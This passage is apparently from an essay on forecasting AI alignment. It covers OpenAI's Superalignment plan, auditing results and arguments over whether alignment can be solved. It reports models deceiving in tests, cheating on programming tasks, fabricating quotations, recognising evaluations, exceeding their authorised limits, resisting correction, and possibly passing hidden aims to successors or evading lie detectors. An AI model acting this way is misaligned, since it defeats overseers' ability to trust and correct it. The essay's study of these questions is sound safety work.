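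Anchoring was the only one of the six biases Kraishan tested that affected the models in the same direction as people. Describing the same choice in terms of gains or losses shifted the models' answers in the opposite direction from people's. All seven models also tended to go against the human pattern on confirmation bias, loss aversion and continuing to invest in a failing project, but these three results could be due to chance because Kraishan used only five scenarios per bias. He found no reliable sign of the sixth, a bias towards whatever comes to mind easily.

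Asking the models to restate every number before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, but by less than a tenth, and this reduction too could be due to chance. A director who wants a model's opinion on a twelve-month target would probably do better not to mention the twelve months when asking.

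## OpenAI's four-year goal for aligning superintelligence

Most of those forecasts were about what AI systems would be able to do. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set a deadline for getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend. On 5 July 2023, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, announced in *Introducing Superalignment* a team that would try to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" within four years. They thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade and admitted that nobody at the company knew how to control it.

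OpenAI called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and said it was "not guaranteed to succeed". It was optimistic because many ideas had shown promise in early experiments, measures of progress were getting better, and researchers could study many of the problems on existing models. It gave no probability of success. In a footnote, it said that solving the problem includes convincing other machine learning and safety researchers that it has been solved.

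### Building a researcher to do the research

OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the system's answers, and training makes it more likely to give the kind they prefer. This works only if people can tell which answer is better. Leike told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that if people reward a system for code in which they find no bugs, it may learn to write either code without bugs or code whose bugs people miss.

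The team therefore planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, make sure the system was trustworthy, and run many copies of it to work out how to align its successors. Leike told Filan, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that he wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of the research tasks. The last few per cent matter because, if people's time is the only limit, a team that automates 90% of its work can do ten times as much, and one that automates 99% can do a hundred times as much.

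To train such a system, people would need help judging its work. In an earlier experiment that Leike described to Wiblin, people looked for flaws in summaries, and those who saw criticisms written by an AI model found about 50% more. But a model might leave out flaws that it can detect, and Leike's team had a way to measure this. Researchers plant a flaw in a piece of work and train the model to tell the flawed version from the original. They then ask it for a written critique. Suppose it picks out the flawed version 90% of the time but mentions the flaw in only 60% of its critiques. The 30-point gap would suggest that people who rely on the critiques are missing problems the model could have reported.

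The team also planned to train some models to deceive people and see whether its checks detected them. The deception would serve a harmless aim, such as running a command that does nothing.

Filan worried that people might train a critic whose objections only sound good, and then use it to train others with the same fault. Leike agreed that this was a valid concern and one of the main questions the team had to answer.

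### Why four years, and how likely

Leike told Wiblin that four years was "kind of a middle ground". Nobody knew how much time there would be, and the team wanted an ambitious deadline that it thought it could meet. He told Filan that he also wanted a result that would still be useful if AI progressed very fast. He worked back from mid-2027 and said the team should be mostly done with the automated researcher after three years. After two years, it should know which techniques to use, so that most of the remaining work would be engineering.

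When Filan mentioned a play-money prediction market that gave the project a 15% chance, Leike replied that the market was about success within four years, which could be a much harder question than whether the plan would work. He put the chance that some version of the plan would align superintelligence at 85%, up from about 60% a year earlier.

The two figures are consistent. If the plan has an 85% chance of working eventually, and an 18% chance of meeting the deadline if it does work, the chance of success by July 2027 is about 15%. Anyone who cites the 85% as Leike's forecast for the four-year goal is confusing the chance that the plan eventually works with the chance that it works by the deadline.

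### The case for optimism

Leike's best argument was that the evidence had been better than he expected. A few years earlier, it had seemed likely that advanced AI would come from systems trained on large collections of games, which might become very capable without learning much about people. Language models instead start with a lot of knowledge about what people want and how they think about morality, and people can tell them what to do. Wiblin objected that a model can know what people want without caring about it. Leike agreed that getting models to care was the main problem but thought understanding was an important first step.

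RLHF had also worked better than Leike expected. When he helped develop it, he thought the team probably wouldn't get it to work that well in the time it had. Later, people preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of a model about a hundred times its size without that training. Leike didn't think RLHF would work on a superintelligence, but he argued that its success should make him more optimistic because its failure would have made him more pessimistic.

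That reasoning is sound, but we can't tell from it how much more optimistic he should have become. To justify going from 60% to 85%, or from odds of 1.5 to about 5.7, the evidence he gained in between had to be nearly four times as likely if the plan would work as if it wouldn't. The success of RLHF on today's models may be weaker evidence than that, because it could easily have worked on them even if aligning superintelligence is out of reach. Inferring later success from early success is the first-step fallacy that Bar-Hillel described. Leike's partial answer was that researchers could measure how well their methods worked and keep improving them, and that they only had to get as far as an automated researcher.

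Leike also argued that judging work is easier than doing it. Choosing a good smartphone is much easier than building one, and reviewing a scientific paper takes less effort than doing the research. If this holds for alignment research, people could get a lot of useful work from systems whose ideas they could never have come up with themselves. But he told Wiblin that some scientists have got away with fake research for decades, and he told Filan that experts disagree about which directions in alignment are promising. Both problems make an automated researcher's work harder to judge than a phone.

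When Wiblin asked Leike for the best objections to his own plan, Leike said that automated research might come too late to help, the methods for assisting human judges might fail, and the team might be measuring the wrong thing. He was more worried about not knowing how well aligned a system was than about how to improve its alignment.

### The promised computing power

OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 to the problem over four years. Leike told Wiblin that this included chips the company had ordered but not yet received.

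Kahn (2024) reported in May, in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never got close to that share. His half-dozen unnamed sources said that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. OpenAI didn't respond to his request for comment. Leike confirmed part of the sources' account after he resigned, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Tech Brew later relayed a *New Yorker* report that the team got only around 1 to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

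But the pledge was vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. The difference is large for a company that keeps buying chips. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, 5% of the 2023 amount would be about 0.6% of the total by the fourth year.

Leike had also told Wiblin that the computing power was for the problem and "not necessarily for this particular team". The team's small share doesn't by itself prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because other teams could have used the rest. But the people with the four-year goal had fewer resources than they had expected.

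### The team ended, but the deadline hadn't passed

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, ten months after the announcement. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members within the company. According to Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, OpenAI said it had moved them into its wider research arm instead of keeping them in a separate team. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, said they would put more emphasis on rigorous testing.

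People sometimes treat the end of the team as proof that the goal was infeasible. The rules of one prediction market, *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?*, allowed this by resolving the market to "no" if the team dissolved and Yudkowsky, a well-known critic of such plans, didn't believe it had already succeeded. The market has since resolved to "no", although the deadline is in July 2027.

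The team worked for ten months with less computing power than planned, so its results can't show what four years with the full amount would have achieved. But a forecast of whether this team would succeed should have allowed for the chance that it would break up, just as Fox's figures for curriculum projects included the 40% of teams that never finished. A forecaster who gave the research good odds, assuming the planned time and computing power, could still have given the team much worse odds.

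On the day of the announcement, NMorrison (2023) opened a Metaculus question on whether OpenAI would announce by the end of June 2027 that it had reached its goal. By June 2026, the 218 forecasters gave this a 1% chance. The forecast only covers an announcement by one company, whose team no longer exists, so we can't infer from it whether the goal was within reach in 2023 or whether anyone else might reach it.

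### What researchers have learned since

Leike moved to Anthropic, one of OpenAI's competitors, and kept working on much the same plan. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he says he is more optimistic than ever, mainly because of results from automated auditing. In these tests, one AI system tries to get another to misbehave, for instance by threatening to shut it down, and a third judges the result. Anthropic's models improved a great deal between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's also improved. One type of misbehaviour, in which a model working on its own acts against the people it works for, fell to nearly zero in Anthropic's models after fairly simple changes to their training.

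Leike calls the tests very imperfect. A model might behave well because it recognises that it is being tested, though Leike thinks this had only a minor effect. Anthropic found and removed some training data that had made one model more likely to recognise tests, and the model ended up both less aware of being tested and better behaved. He can't say the same for other companies' models.

The audits also cover only systems whose work people can still read and understand. Leike calls this alignment "on easy mode" and says aligning systems whose work people can't follow remains unsolved. His team spent much of 2025 on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, meaning tasks with no clear way to grade the result. The team made little progress and doesn't really know why.

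This matters for the plan because alignment research is itself such a task. By the schedule Leike gave in 2023, most of the remaining work should have been engineering by mid-2025, but in January 2026 this was still an open research question. By then, though, Anthropic's model Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code, and he described the automated researcher as "in sight" about half a year before the date on his old schedule.

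He suggests several ways around the grading problem. Researchers could concentrate on areas where they can measure progress, or let models try many ideas and have them repeat the most interesting experiments. A commenter on the post objects that copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Human scientists catch each other's mistakes partly because they think differently. If a flawed result has a 10% chance of getting past one check, it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting past five independent checks, but still a 10% chance if the five checks are done by copies with the same blind spot.

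In September 2026, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. The same month, Altman agreed with Anthropic's chief executive that "we need to pace the frontier". So good audit results in 2025 didn't mean that companies could reliably align their next models. But OpenAI's tests did catch the failure, and Leike had said in 2023 that knowing how well aligned a system is would solve a large part of the alignment problem. We can't infer much about systems far smarter than people from either the audits or the shelved model.

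### Five steps at 80%

The plan needed several things to go right. We could divide it into five steps:

1. AI models become good enough to do alignment research.
2. Researchers train one to do that research honestly.
3. Their checks can tell it apart from a model that only pretends to be honest.
4. It finds a way to align much smarter systems.
5. Other researchers accept the evidence by July 2027.

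If each of the five steps has an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones succeeded, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The 80% is invented, but the result is low because every step has to succeed, as with the bridge that needed seven things to go right.

A second route to the same goal helps a lot. If another plan with the same odds is fully independent of the first, the chance that at least one works is

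1 − (1 − 0.33)² ≈ 0.55

or 55%. Leike had something like this in mind when he told Filan that the team could train two models by different methods and have them check each other. But those two routes would share most of their steps. If they differ only in how researchers train the model, the chance is 0.8⁴ × (1 − 0.2²), or about 39%. A second training method doesn't help if the checks don't work.

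For a single five-step plan to have an 85% chance of succeeding, each step would need about a 97% chance. With two independent routes, about 91% per step would be enough. Leike's figure was for "some version" of the plan, which allows for other routes and more time, so it is less extreme than the first calculation makes it look.

### When multiplying gives too low a number

The same method can make a goal look less feasible than it is. People who multiply separate estimates for each step often forget that success at one step can make the others more likely. Suppose there is a 75% chance that alignment is fairly easy, in which case each of the five steps has a 95% chance. If it is hard, each has only a 35% chance. Each step then has an 80% chance overall, as before, but the chance that all five succeed is

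0.75 × 0.95⁵ + 0.25 × 0.35⁵ ≈ 0.58

or 58% instead of 33%.

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the chance that by 2043 AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They multiplied ten probabilities, each meant to be conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded.

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
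| AI systems can learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running one costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Economic depressions don't derail progress | 95% |
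| All ten | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low number. Small errors in the probabilities also compound. If someone gives each of ten steps a 60% chance when the right figure is 70%, they get 0.6% instead of 2.8%.

The steps for cost and chip production show how dependence can matter, since both are easier if AI needs little computing power. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it needs little. In that case, AI has a 75% chance of being cheap enough, and companies have a 95% chance of making enough chips. If it needs a lot, the chances are 1% and 34%. The overall chances are then about 16% and 46%, as in the table. Multiplying them gives 7%, but the chance of both is about 14.5% because they tend to happen together.

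Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they raised their estimate for chip production to account for this kind of dependence, and that they described the steps generally enough to cover different routes. Even if they raised the chip estimate too little, doubling the final result would only bring it to 0.8%. The most sceptical judges of the essay contest they had entered started from 10%, and it would take several such errors to reach that. Their goal is also very demanding, since AI that did all office work but no physical work wouldn't count. Nobody can say before 2043 whether they were too pessimistic.

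A planner can guard against both errors by estimating the chance that the whole plan succeeds as well as the chance that each step does. If she gives the plan an 85% chance but her figures for the steps multiply to 33%, at least one of her estimates is wrong, and she should find out which before she gives a funder either number.

### Was anyone biased?

The four-year deadline may have acted as an anchor, as target dates do in software projects. Leike explained the choice by citing ambition and how soon powerful systems might arrive, but he gave no estimate of how long the research would take. He then worked out his milestones by counting back from the deadline. Superintelligence might arrive soon, which is a good reason to want a solution soon but doesn't make one more likely.

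Even so, there is no evidence that the date changed his judgement. To show that it did, we would need an estimate he made before anyone had suggested four years. His 85% estimate wasn't tied to the deadline, and he didn't give a probability of meeting it in either interview.

In 2026 Leike wrote that his job is "not to align superintelligence directly" and that it would be enough to build a trustworthy model as good as people at alignment research. He didn't switch to this easier goal because the original proved too hard. It was already part of the plan in 2023, when he told Wiblin that the real task was to align the next model, which he called "GPT-N+1", and that people alive today might not be able to align a superintelligence.

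Leike did change how much he counted as the job. In 2023 he agreed with Filan that the four-year goal included using the automated researcher to solve the rest of the problem. If we judge the original goal only by how close researchers are to building the automated researcher, we will overrate the goal's feasibility. The remaining steps could be risky even if each looks safe. If every model has a 95% chance of correctly aligning the next, the chance of getting through ten generations is only about 60%. Leike expects people and better tools to check each generation, which might make each step much more likely to succeed. People also dispute whether the last step is possible at all.

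Finally, Leike had a stake in the plan, since he led the team and was recruiting for it when he gave both interviews. He told Filan that it is easy to convince yourself of things "that you're incentivized to be convinced of", and he wanted independent experts to assess the team's work for this reason.

Wishful thinking doesn't fully explain his later behaviour. He criticised OpenAI publicly when he left, and he reported his team's failure with fuzzy tasks. In early 2025, when several new models lied or cheated in tests, he wrote a worried memo to his colleagues at Anthropic, which he now says "didn't age well". If so, he was too pessimistic that time. But he still works for a company that sells AI, and his job could have made him more optimistic. His optimism could also have come first, since people who think alignment is solvable are more likely to spend their careers on it.

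A stake in AI doesn't always produce optimistic forecasts. Sanders was working at OpenAI when he and Allyn-Feuer put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%. We can't tell from a handful of forecasters how much their jobs influenced them. It would be more useful to give Leike's evidence to researchers who have nothing to gain from the plan and ask them for estimates, with and without the 2027 deadline.

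## Comparisons used to argue that alignment can or cannot be solved

No one has built a superintelligence yet, so people who disagree about whether one could be aligned often argue by comparison. Optimists compare the task with building bridges and steam engines, which engineers made safe by learning from failures. Pessimists compare it with launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs. A few people compare it with building a perpetual motion machine, which no amount of work could achieve. The comparisons concern different things: how much work alignment needs, whether people will get a second try, and whether a solution exists.

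### From the steam engine to P versus NP

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew the best-known scale of how hard alignment might be, with five levels: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP and impossible. P versus NP is the unsolved mathematical question of whether every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly is also one a computer can solve quickly. Someone who is unsure how hard alignment is can spread her probability over several levels. Campaigners for cancer research had mentioned Apollo to make a cure seem close, but on Olah's scale it stands for a problem that takes enormous effort.

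Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, used the scale in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025). He thinks most current models are pretty well aligned. He writes that if developers only have to train away bad behaviour that is easy to detect, "we are very much in the trivial/steam engine world", and he doesn't expect them to fail. But he thinks alignment could be as hard as the Apollo programme, because little of the evidence so far rules that out. He is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP.

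His reason is that developers have met only the easy versions of the problems he worries about. In early 2024 he listed three ways in which training could produce a model with bad aims, and gave each a chance of being catastrophic:

- Training on text alone produces such a model (5–10%).
- Further training with rewards brings out a bad character that the model learned from text (10–15%).
- Rewards for long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, favour models that seek power and hide their aims (20–25%).

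By late 2025 he had lowered the first figure, for the danger that had worried him least, to 1–5%. If we take the midpoints and treat the three dangers as independent, the chance that at least one is catastrophic falls only from about 37% in 2024 to about 34%. Developers had not yet done much training of the third kind, so there was little evidence about it either way.

*How hard a problem is alignment?*, an essay from early 2026, tries to measure Olah's levels in person-years (one person-year is one person working full-time for a year).

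| Problem | Estimated work so far | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety, about 1700 to 1900 | 15,000–30,000 person-years | Reasonably safe by 1900 |
| Rocketry, up to the end of Apollo | About 3.5 million | Six moon landings in seven attempts |
| P versus NP, since 1971 | 3,000–6,000 | Unsolved |
| AI safety and alignment, since 2001 | 3,600–27,000 | Unsolved |

AI models produced these estimates, and they disagreed widely about the last one. The essay's guess is that researchers have done 10 to 20% of the work on alignment, which would put the total between 18,000 and 270,000 person-years. The low end is within the range for steam engines, and the high end is less than a tenth of the figure for Apollo. But if most research on today's models won't apply to superintelligence, the share of work done would be near zero, and the total could be almost anything.

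The table also shows that Olah's scale doesn't measure effort alone, since mathematicians have spent less time on P versus NP than engineers spent on steam safety. In Armstrong and Sotala's terms, Apollo was mostly grind, while P versus NP needs an insight that funding can't reliably produce.

A problem that needs little work can still be deadly if people have to solve it on the first try. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, a reply to Hubinger, gives the example of Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot's steam-powered vehicle, built in 1769. Thomas Savery had patented a steam pump in 1698, but pumps don't move, so they had never needed brakes. Cugnot's vehicle had none either, and according to one story he drove it into a wall. He could have repaired it afterwards, but developers who overlook something comparable in a superintelligence might not get a chance to fix their mistake.

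Some commenters thought this misread the scale. If the scale measures the total effort of making AI safe, a problem that allows no second try ranks higher on it. One also objected that the story shows only that a new problem can appear at any step, not that one is likely to. Both objections seem fair, and they mean that "as hard as the steam engine" is too vague to argue about until the speaker says whether she means the amount of work or the chance to learn from crashes.

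### Probes and reactors

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compare alignment with space probes and nuclear reactors in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Engineers can test a probe only on the ground, but it has to work in space. Similarly, they argue, developers can safely test an AI system only while it is too weak to overpower them, but their methods must still work once it is strong enough.

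Engineers can fix some faults in a distant probe as long as it still receives their commands. In 1982, they sent new software to Viking 1, which had landed on Mars in 1976, and accidentally overwrote the data it used to point its antenna. They might have been able to correct a similar mistake elsewhere in the software, but this one cut off contact with the lander, so they could not send a correction. An AI system that resisted changes to its aims would have the same kind of fault, because the resistance would interfere with attempts to correct it.

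AI systems that help build better AI systems might improve too fast for people to react, as a nuclear chain reaction can grow too fast to control. If each generation of the reaction is 1% larger than the last, and there are a thousand generations a second, the reaction grows about 21,000-fold in one second. Operators can control a reactor because a small share of the neutrons, less than 1%, appears after a delay of seconds, and designers make sure that the reaction can't keep going without them.

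Engineers have run hundreds of reactors for decades with few serious accidents, so the reactor comparison is less gloomy than it first appears. However, physicists discovered delayed neutrons in 1939, three years before anyone built a reactor. Alignment researchers don't know of any comparable fact that would give them time.

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky writes that human science could overcome every difficulty he lists if people had 100 years and could retry as often as they liked. He worries that they will have to succeed on the "first critical try". His example comes from neural networks. For decades, most networks used a sigmoid, a complicated function that works badly in networks with many layers. A much simpler function, which takes the larger of its input and zero, works far better, but researchers took decades to find it and establish that it worked. Alignment may have equally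 simple answers that people would discover too late.

### Learning from each version

Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he thinks current methods will be enough. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes him as writing, "We can fail at it many times and still be OK." He compares alignment to building bridges, where engineers use what they learn from a collapse in their next design. He doesn't expect a new model to gain a sudden, decisive advantage over everyone else, because models are expensive to build and improve fairly slowly during training, and progress so far has been very smooth.

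In *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, he adds that language models learn what people consider good from human writing, and that further training strengthens this. He cites an experiment by Cundy and Gleave in which training a model against a lie detector that reads its internal activity reduced its rate of lying from 25% to 5%. He expects developers to use each aligned model to help supervise the next.

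Readers disputed Garriga-Alonso's claim that it is hard to make models dishonest. One cited Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, which cheated on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time even when it was instructed not to. Another showed him a conversation in which ChatGPT invented quotations from a scanned document. He conceded that this was "a bit of an update". These cases count against his view that models are already honest, but they fit his comparison with bridges quite well, because people noticed the faults and could work on them.

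Leike also argues in *Alignment is not solved* that an automated alignment researcher will emerge from many small improvements to existing models, so developers can improve their safeguards at the same pace.

Hubinger replied to Garriga-Alonso that a misaligned model wouldn't have to overpower anyone. Developers will probably use it to help design its successor, and it could secretly pass its own aims on to that successor. Reversing the results of a few experiments might be enough. A faulty bridge doesn't help design the next one, so the comparison with bridges fails on this point.

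They also disagree about how far each model will be ahead of the one supervising it. Hubinger thinks the gap keeps growing because progress is exponential. Another researcher objected that whether the gap grows depends on the unit. Suppose four successive models can do tasks that take a person 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. The gaps between them grow if measured in hours (1, 2 and 4) but are all the same if measured in doublings. It would be more useful to know how often each model catches the next one's serious mistakes, which neither unit measures.

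The share of faults that developers catch and repair in time can greatly affect the risk of disaster, even when their training methods are equally good. Suppose each of ten successive models has a 20% chance of a serious fault. If developers catch and repair 95% of such faults in time, each model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and the chance of getting through all ten without a disaster is about 90%. If they catch and repair only half in time, that chance falls to about 35%.

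### Why Dalrymple lowered his estimate

In January 2026, according to Transformer, David Dalrymple lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if researchers make no further progress on alignment. He was then a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

Like Leike, Dalrymple had changed his comparison from game-playing systems to language models. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program, became better than any person at the board game Go by playing against itself. Dalrymple had taken it and similar programs as strong evidence that a system could become very capable without becoming moral. In *Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, a dialogue with Gabriel Alfour, he argues that the most efficient way to make language models good at strategy turned out to involve learning almost all human concepts and making them more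 coherent. He thinks that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, models went from merely mirroring human values to grasping what it means to be good.

Dalrymple lowered his probability that AI will cause extinction from about 45% to 6.5%, or from odds of 0.82 to 0.07. To justify that change, his new evidence must have been about 12 times as likely if AI won't cause extinction as if it will. Much of that evidence came from his own long conversations with models. Alfour replies that models give contradictory answers about what is good, depending on how people ask, and that the answers people get tend to reflect their own psychology. If a model that understood goodness and a model that echoed its user would both have given Dalrymple much the same answers, the conversations can't support so large a change.

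Dalrymple agrees that models still often try to deceive their users. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview by The Cognitive Revolution, he put the risk below 5% but said he "can't even transfer" his evidence. Other people therefore have little reason to adopt his number, but they can check whether future systems will be more like AlphaGo Zero or a language model. The answer may change if developers rely more on rewards and less on human writing.

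He also hopes, according to the introduction to *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, that some models are already aligned well enough to stay aligned as they reflect and improve. If so, they might correct their own errors even after people can no longer find them. One commenter on the steam engine essay argues that a system will correct mistakes in how it pursues its aim, but if developers gave it a slightly wrong aim, it will get better at pursuing that wrong aim.

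### Which problems people remember

Remmelt Ellen, who argues that nobody can keep advanced AI safe in the long term, thinks researchers take too much comfort from solved problems. Engineers mostly hear about problems that turned out to be solvable, so those are a false anchor for judging a new one.

Suppose people attempt 100 hard goals and reach 20. Later generations remember 18 of the successes (90%) but only 8 of the failures (10%). Someone who judges from these 26 goals will conclude that people reach about 69% of hard goals, when the true figure is 20%.

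If she knew how much more often people remember successes than failures, she could correct for it. The remembered odds of success are 18 to 8, or 2.25. A success was nine times as likely to be remembered as a failure, so the true odds are 2.25/9, or 0.25, a 20% chance. In practice nobody knows these rates, because nobody has a complete list of failed goals.

The argument removes a reason for confidence, but it doesn't show that alignment is impossible. The 80 failures in the example could all have been solvable goals for which people ran out of time or money. Ellen's own examples are selective too. In *The Control Problem*, he lists perpetual motion and David Hilbert's attempt to secure the foundations of mathematics, and elsewhere he adds squaring the circle. People remember these failures because someone showed that success was impossible, so these failures are no more typical of hard problems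 than the moon landing is. Ellen accepts that flying machines once seemed impossible, and that alignment could be solvable but extremely hard.

It is also doubtful that solved problems explain the optimism in the field. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) quotes an older passage in which Yudkowsky uses aeroplanes, nuclear energy and flights to the moon to warn against calling a challenge impossible too quickly, since a single success refutes the claim that nobody can ever do something. He added that even if people could solve the problem, they would probably not get around to it in time. Leike and Garriga-Alonso base their optimism mainly on tests of AI models. Ellen's charge does apply to anyone who argues that alignment must be solvable because people once called flight impossible. Nobody seems to have run an experiment on whether such examples make researchers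 more hopeful.

Ellen also points out that the problem has remained unsolved for two decades. That is evidence, but not very strong evidence. Suppose someone starts with a 50% chance that alignment is solvable, and thinks that if it is, researchers had a 30% chance of solving it by now. Since they haven't, her estimate should fall to

0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 0.41

or about 41%. If she never expected a solution before powerful AI systems existed to test it on, the 30% is too high and her estimate should fall by less.

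### What an impossibility proof would have to show

Yudkowsky says "impossible" can mean either that someone has proved from stated assumptions that a thing can't be done, or "I can't see any way to do that". He says he has only ever used the word in the second sense. Yampolskiy and Ellen want to establish impossibility in the first sense.

Yampolskiy points out that nobody has shown the control of advanced AI to be possible even in principle. He thinks computer scientists should show that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it. But the lack of a proof doesn't mean control is impossible, and mathematicians work on P versus NP without knowing whether anyone can settle it. The inventors of the aeroplane at least knew that flight was possible, because they could see birds fly. The closest equivalent for alignment is that some people are kind, as Yudkowsky observes, but no person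 is far more intelligent than everyone else.

Ellen argues that control must fail. To control its effects on the world, an AI system has to detect what is happening, model it, predict what its actions would do, compare that with its aims, and correct course. Every step misses something, because sensors don't pick up everything and tiny disturbances can grow into large ones. His concern is machinery that maintains itself and makes its own spare parts without human help. He argues that, over time, the parts that spread will be those that happen to create the conditions such parts need, whatever aims the designers gave the system. He calls this process substrate-needs convergence. The conditions these parts need would be deadly for people. Making silicon chips, for example, requires temperatures above 1,400°C.

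One commenter replied that this is a reason to think alignment is difficult in practice, but doesn't make it logically impossible. The commenter argued that designers could make AI systems care for people even though the systems haven't evolved to, and that a society can resist a tempting course of action for generations, as in India, where the Hindu majority has never accepted eating cattle. Ellen answered that examples from human society don't carry over to machines, and that a few machines that ignored the restraint would be enough to end civilisation. He also said that even practical impossibility would justify restricting AI companies, which may be true but is a different claim from the one he set out to prove. His post leaves out the formal reasoning to keep it short, so readers can't check the proof there.

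The famous impossible goals have exact definitions, which is why people could settle them.

| Goal | Why nobody can reach it | What people can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| A machine that does work forever without fuel | It would have to create energy | Nothing that comes close |
| Using a ruler without markings and a compass to draw a square with the same area as a given circle | In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that π is the wrong kind of number | Draw a square whose area is correct to within one part in ten million |
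| Axioms that settle every mathematical question, with a proof that they never contradict each other (Hilbert's programme) | Kurt Gödel proved around 1930 that any consistent axioms rich enough for arithmetic leave some questions open | Prove a great many theorems anyway |
| A shared database that is always up to date and always available, even when a connection breaks | Computers that are cut off from each other can't learn of each other's changes | Give up one of the two until the connection is back |

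Ellen includes the database in his list, yet banks run shared databases every day. When a cash machine loses its connection, the bank can either refuse withdrawals or risk paying out money that a customer no longer has. Many banks compromise by allowing small withdrawals and accepting the occasional loss, but no similar compromise is available for perpetual motion.

Alignment resembles the database if people can accept a small risk, and perpetual motion if they need a perfect guarantee. Yampolskiy thinks AI can be made safer but never 100% safe, and that this isn't enough when human existence is at stake. Even if he is right about the first part, the second is a judgement about how much risk to accept, which a mathematical proof can't settle. People already accept some risk when they cross bridges that nobody has guaranteed to be safe.

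But they would want the risk of extinction to be far lower than that of a bridge collapsing. According to Transformer, Stuart Russell, an AI professor who believes safe AI is possible, said in December 2025 that companies "need to make the AI systems millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors. If the risk today were 5%, making it a million times smaller would bring it to 1 in 20 million.

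A guarantee for all time is harder still. With a constant risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of a disaster is about 1% in a century but 63% in 10,000 years, and it approaches certainty after that. But the risk might fall over time. If it were 1% in the first century and halved in every later one, the chance of avoiding disaster forever would be about 98%. A proof that control is always incomplete therefore isn't enough. Ellen also has to show that the risk won't fall quickly enough, which his argument about self-maintaining machinery is meant to do.

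Yampolskiy also concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps rewriting itself. A proof that people can't control every possible system of this kind wouldn't rule out building one they can control. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell for every program whether it will ever stop, but programmers can prove that many particular programs do. Yampolskiy says that people can fully verify a simple program that plays noughts and crosses, but that technological progress will eventually force them to face the hardest case. That prediction depends on what people choose to build, and they could decide not to build a self-rewriting superintelligence.

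### Can people still correct errors in systems that surpass them?

Alignment is like building bridges if people can still find and repair serious faults in AI systems more capable than themselves, and like launching a space probe if they can't. This is true whether alignment takes as much work as the Apollo program or has a simple solution.

So far, people have been able to correct many faults. Hubinger wrote in 2025 that people could still understand what models were doing by reviewing their behaviour directly. The misaligned models researchers had found were easy to recognise, partly because they wrote down their bad reasoning openly. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 showed that the model didn't reliably stay within its limits, and the company could shelve the release. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) makes the broader claim that models have become more aligned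 as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

There is much less evidence about systems that people can't follow. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods for supervising more capable systems have worked better than he expected, but he still thinks "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far more capable than people. Hubinger also sees signs that models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested.

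He hopes that people can keep checking models by reading their internal activity. A more capable model can pretend more convincingly, but it won't necessarily be better at keeping thoughts of the pretence out of that activity. Developers would still have to fix any fault they detect, and if they train a model until the detector no longer flags it, the model may have learned to evade the detector. Cundy and Gleave's lie detector kept working throughout training, which is encouraging, but they tested it on a model much weaker than a superintelligence.

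Researchers can study the question before such systems exist. They can train hidden faults into a model and ask weaker models or people to find and repair them, then repeat the test with a larger gap in ability. Suppose the supervisors repair 95% of the faults at first. Repairing 90% when the gap is three times as large would support the comparison with bridges, while repairing only 40% would make the comparison with probes closer. Faults that researchers plant may be easier to find than faults that arise by accident, so a good result would be weaker evidence than a bad one.

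## Charges of motivated reasoning in the AI safety debate

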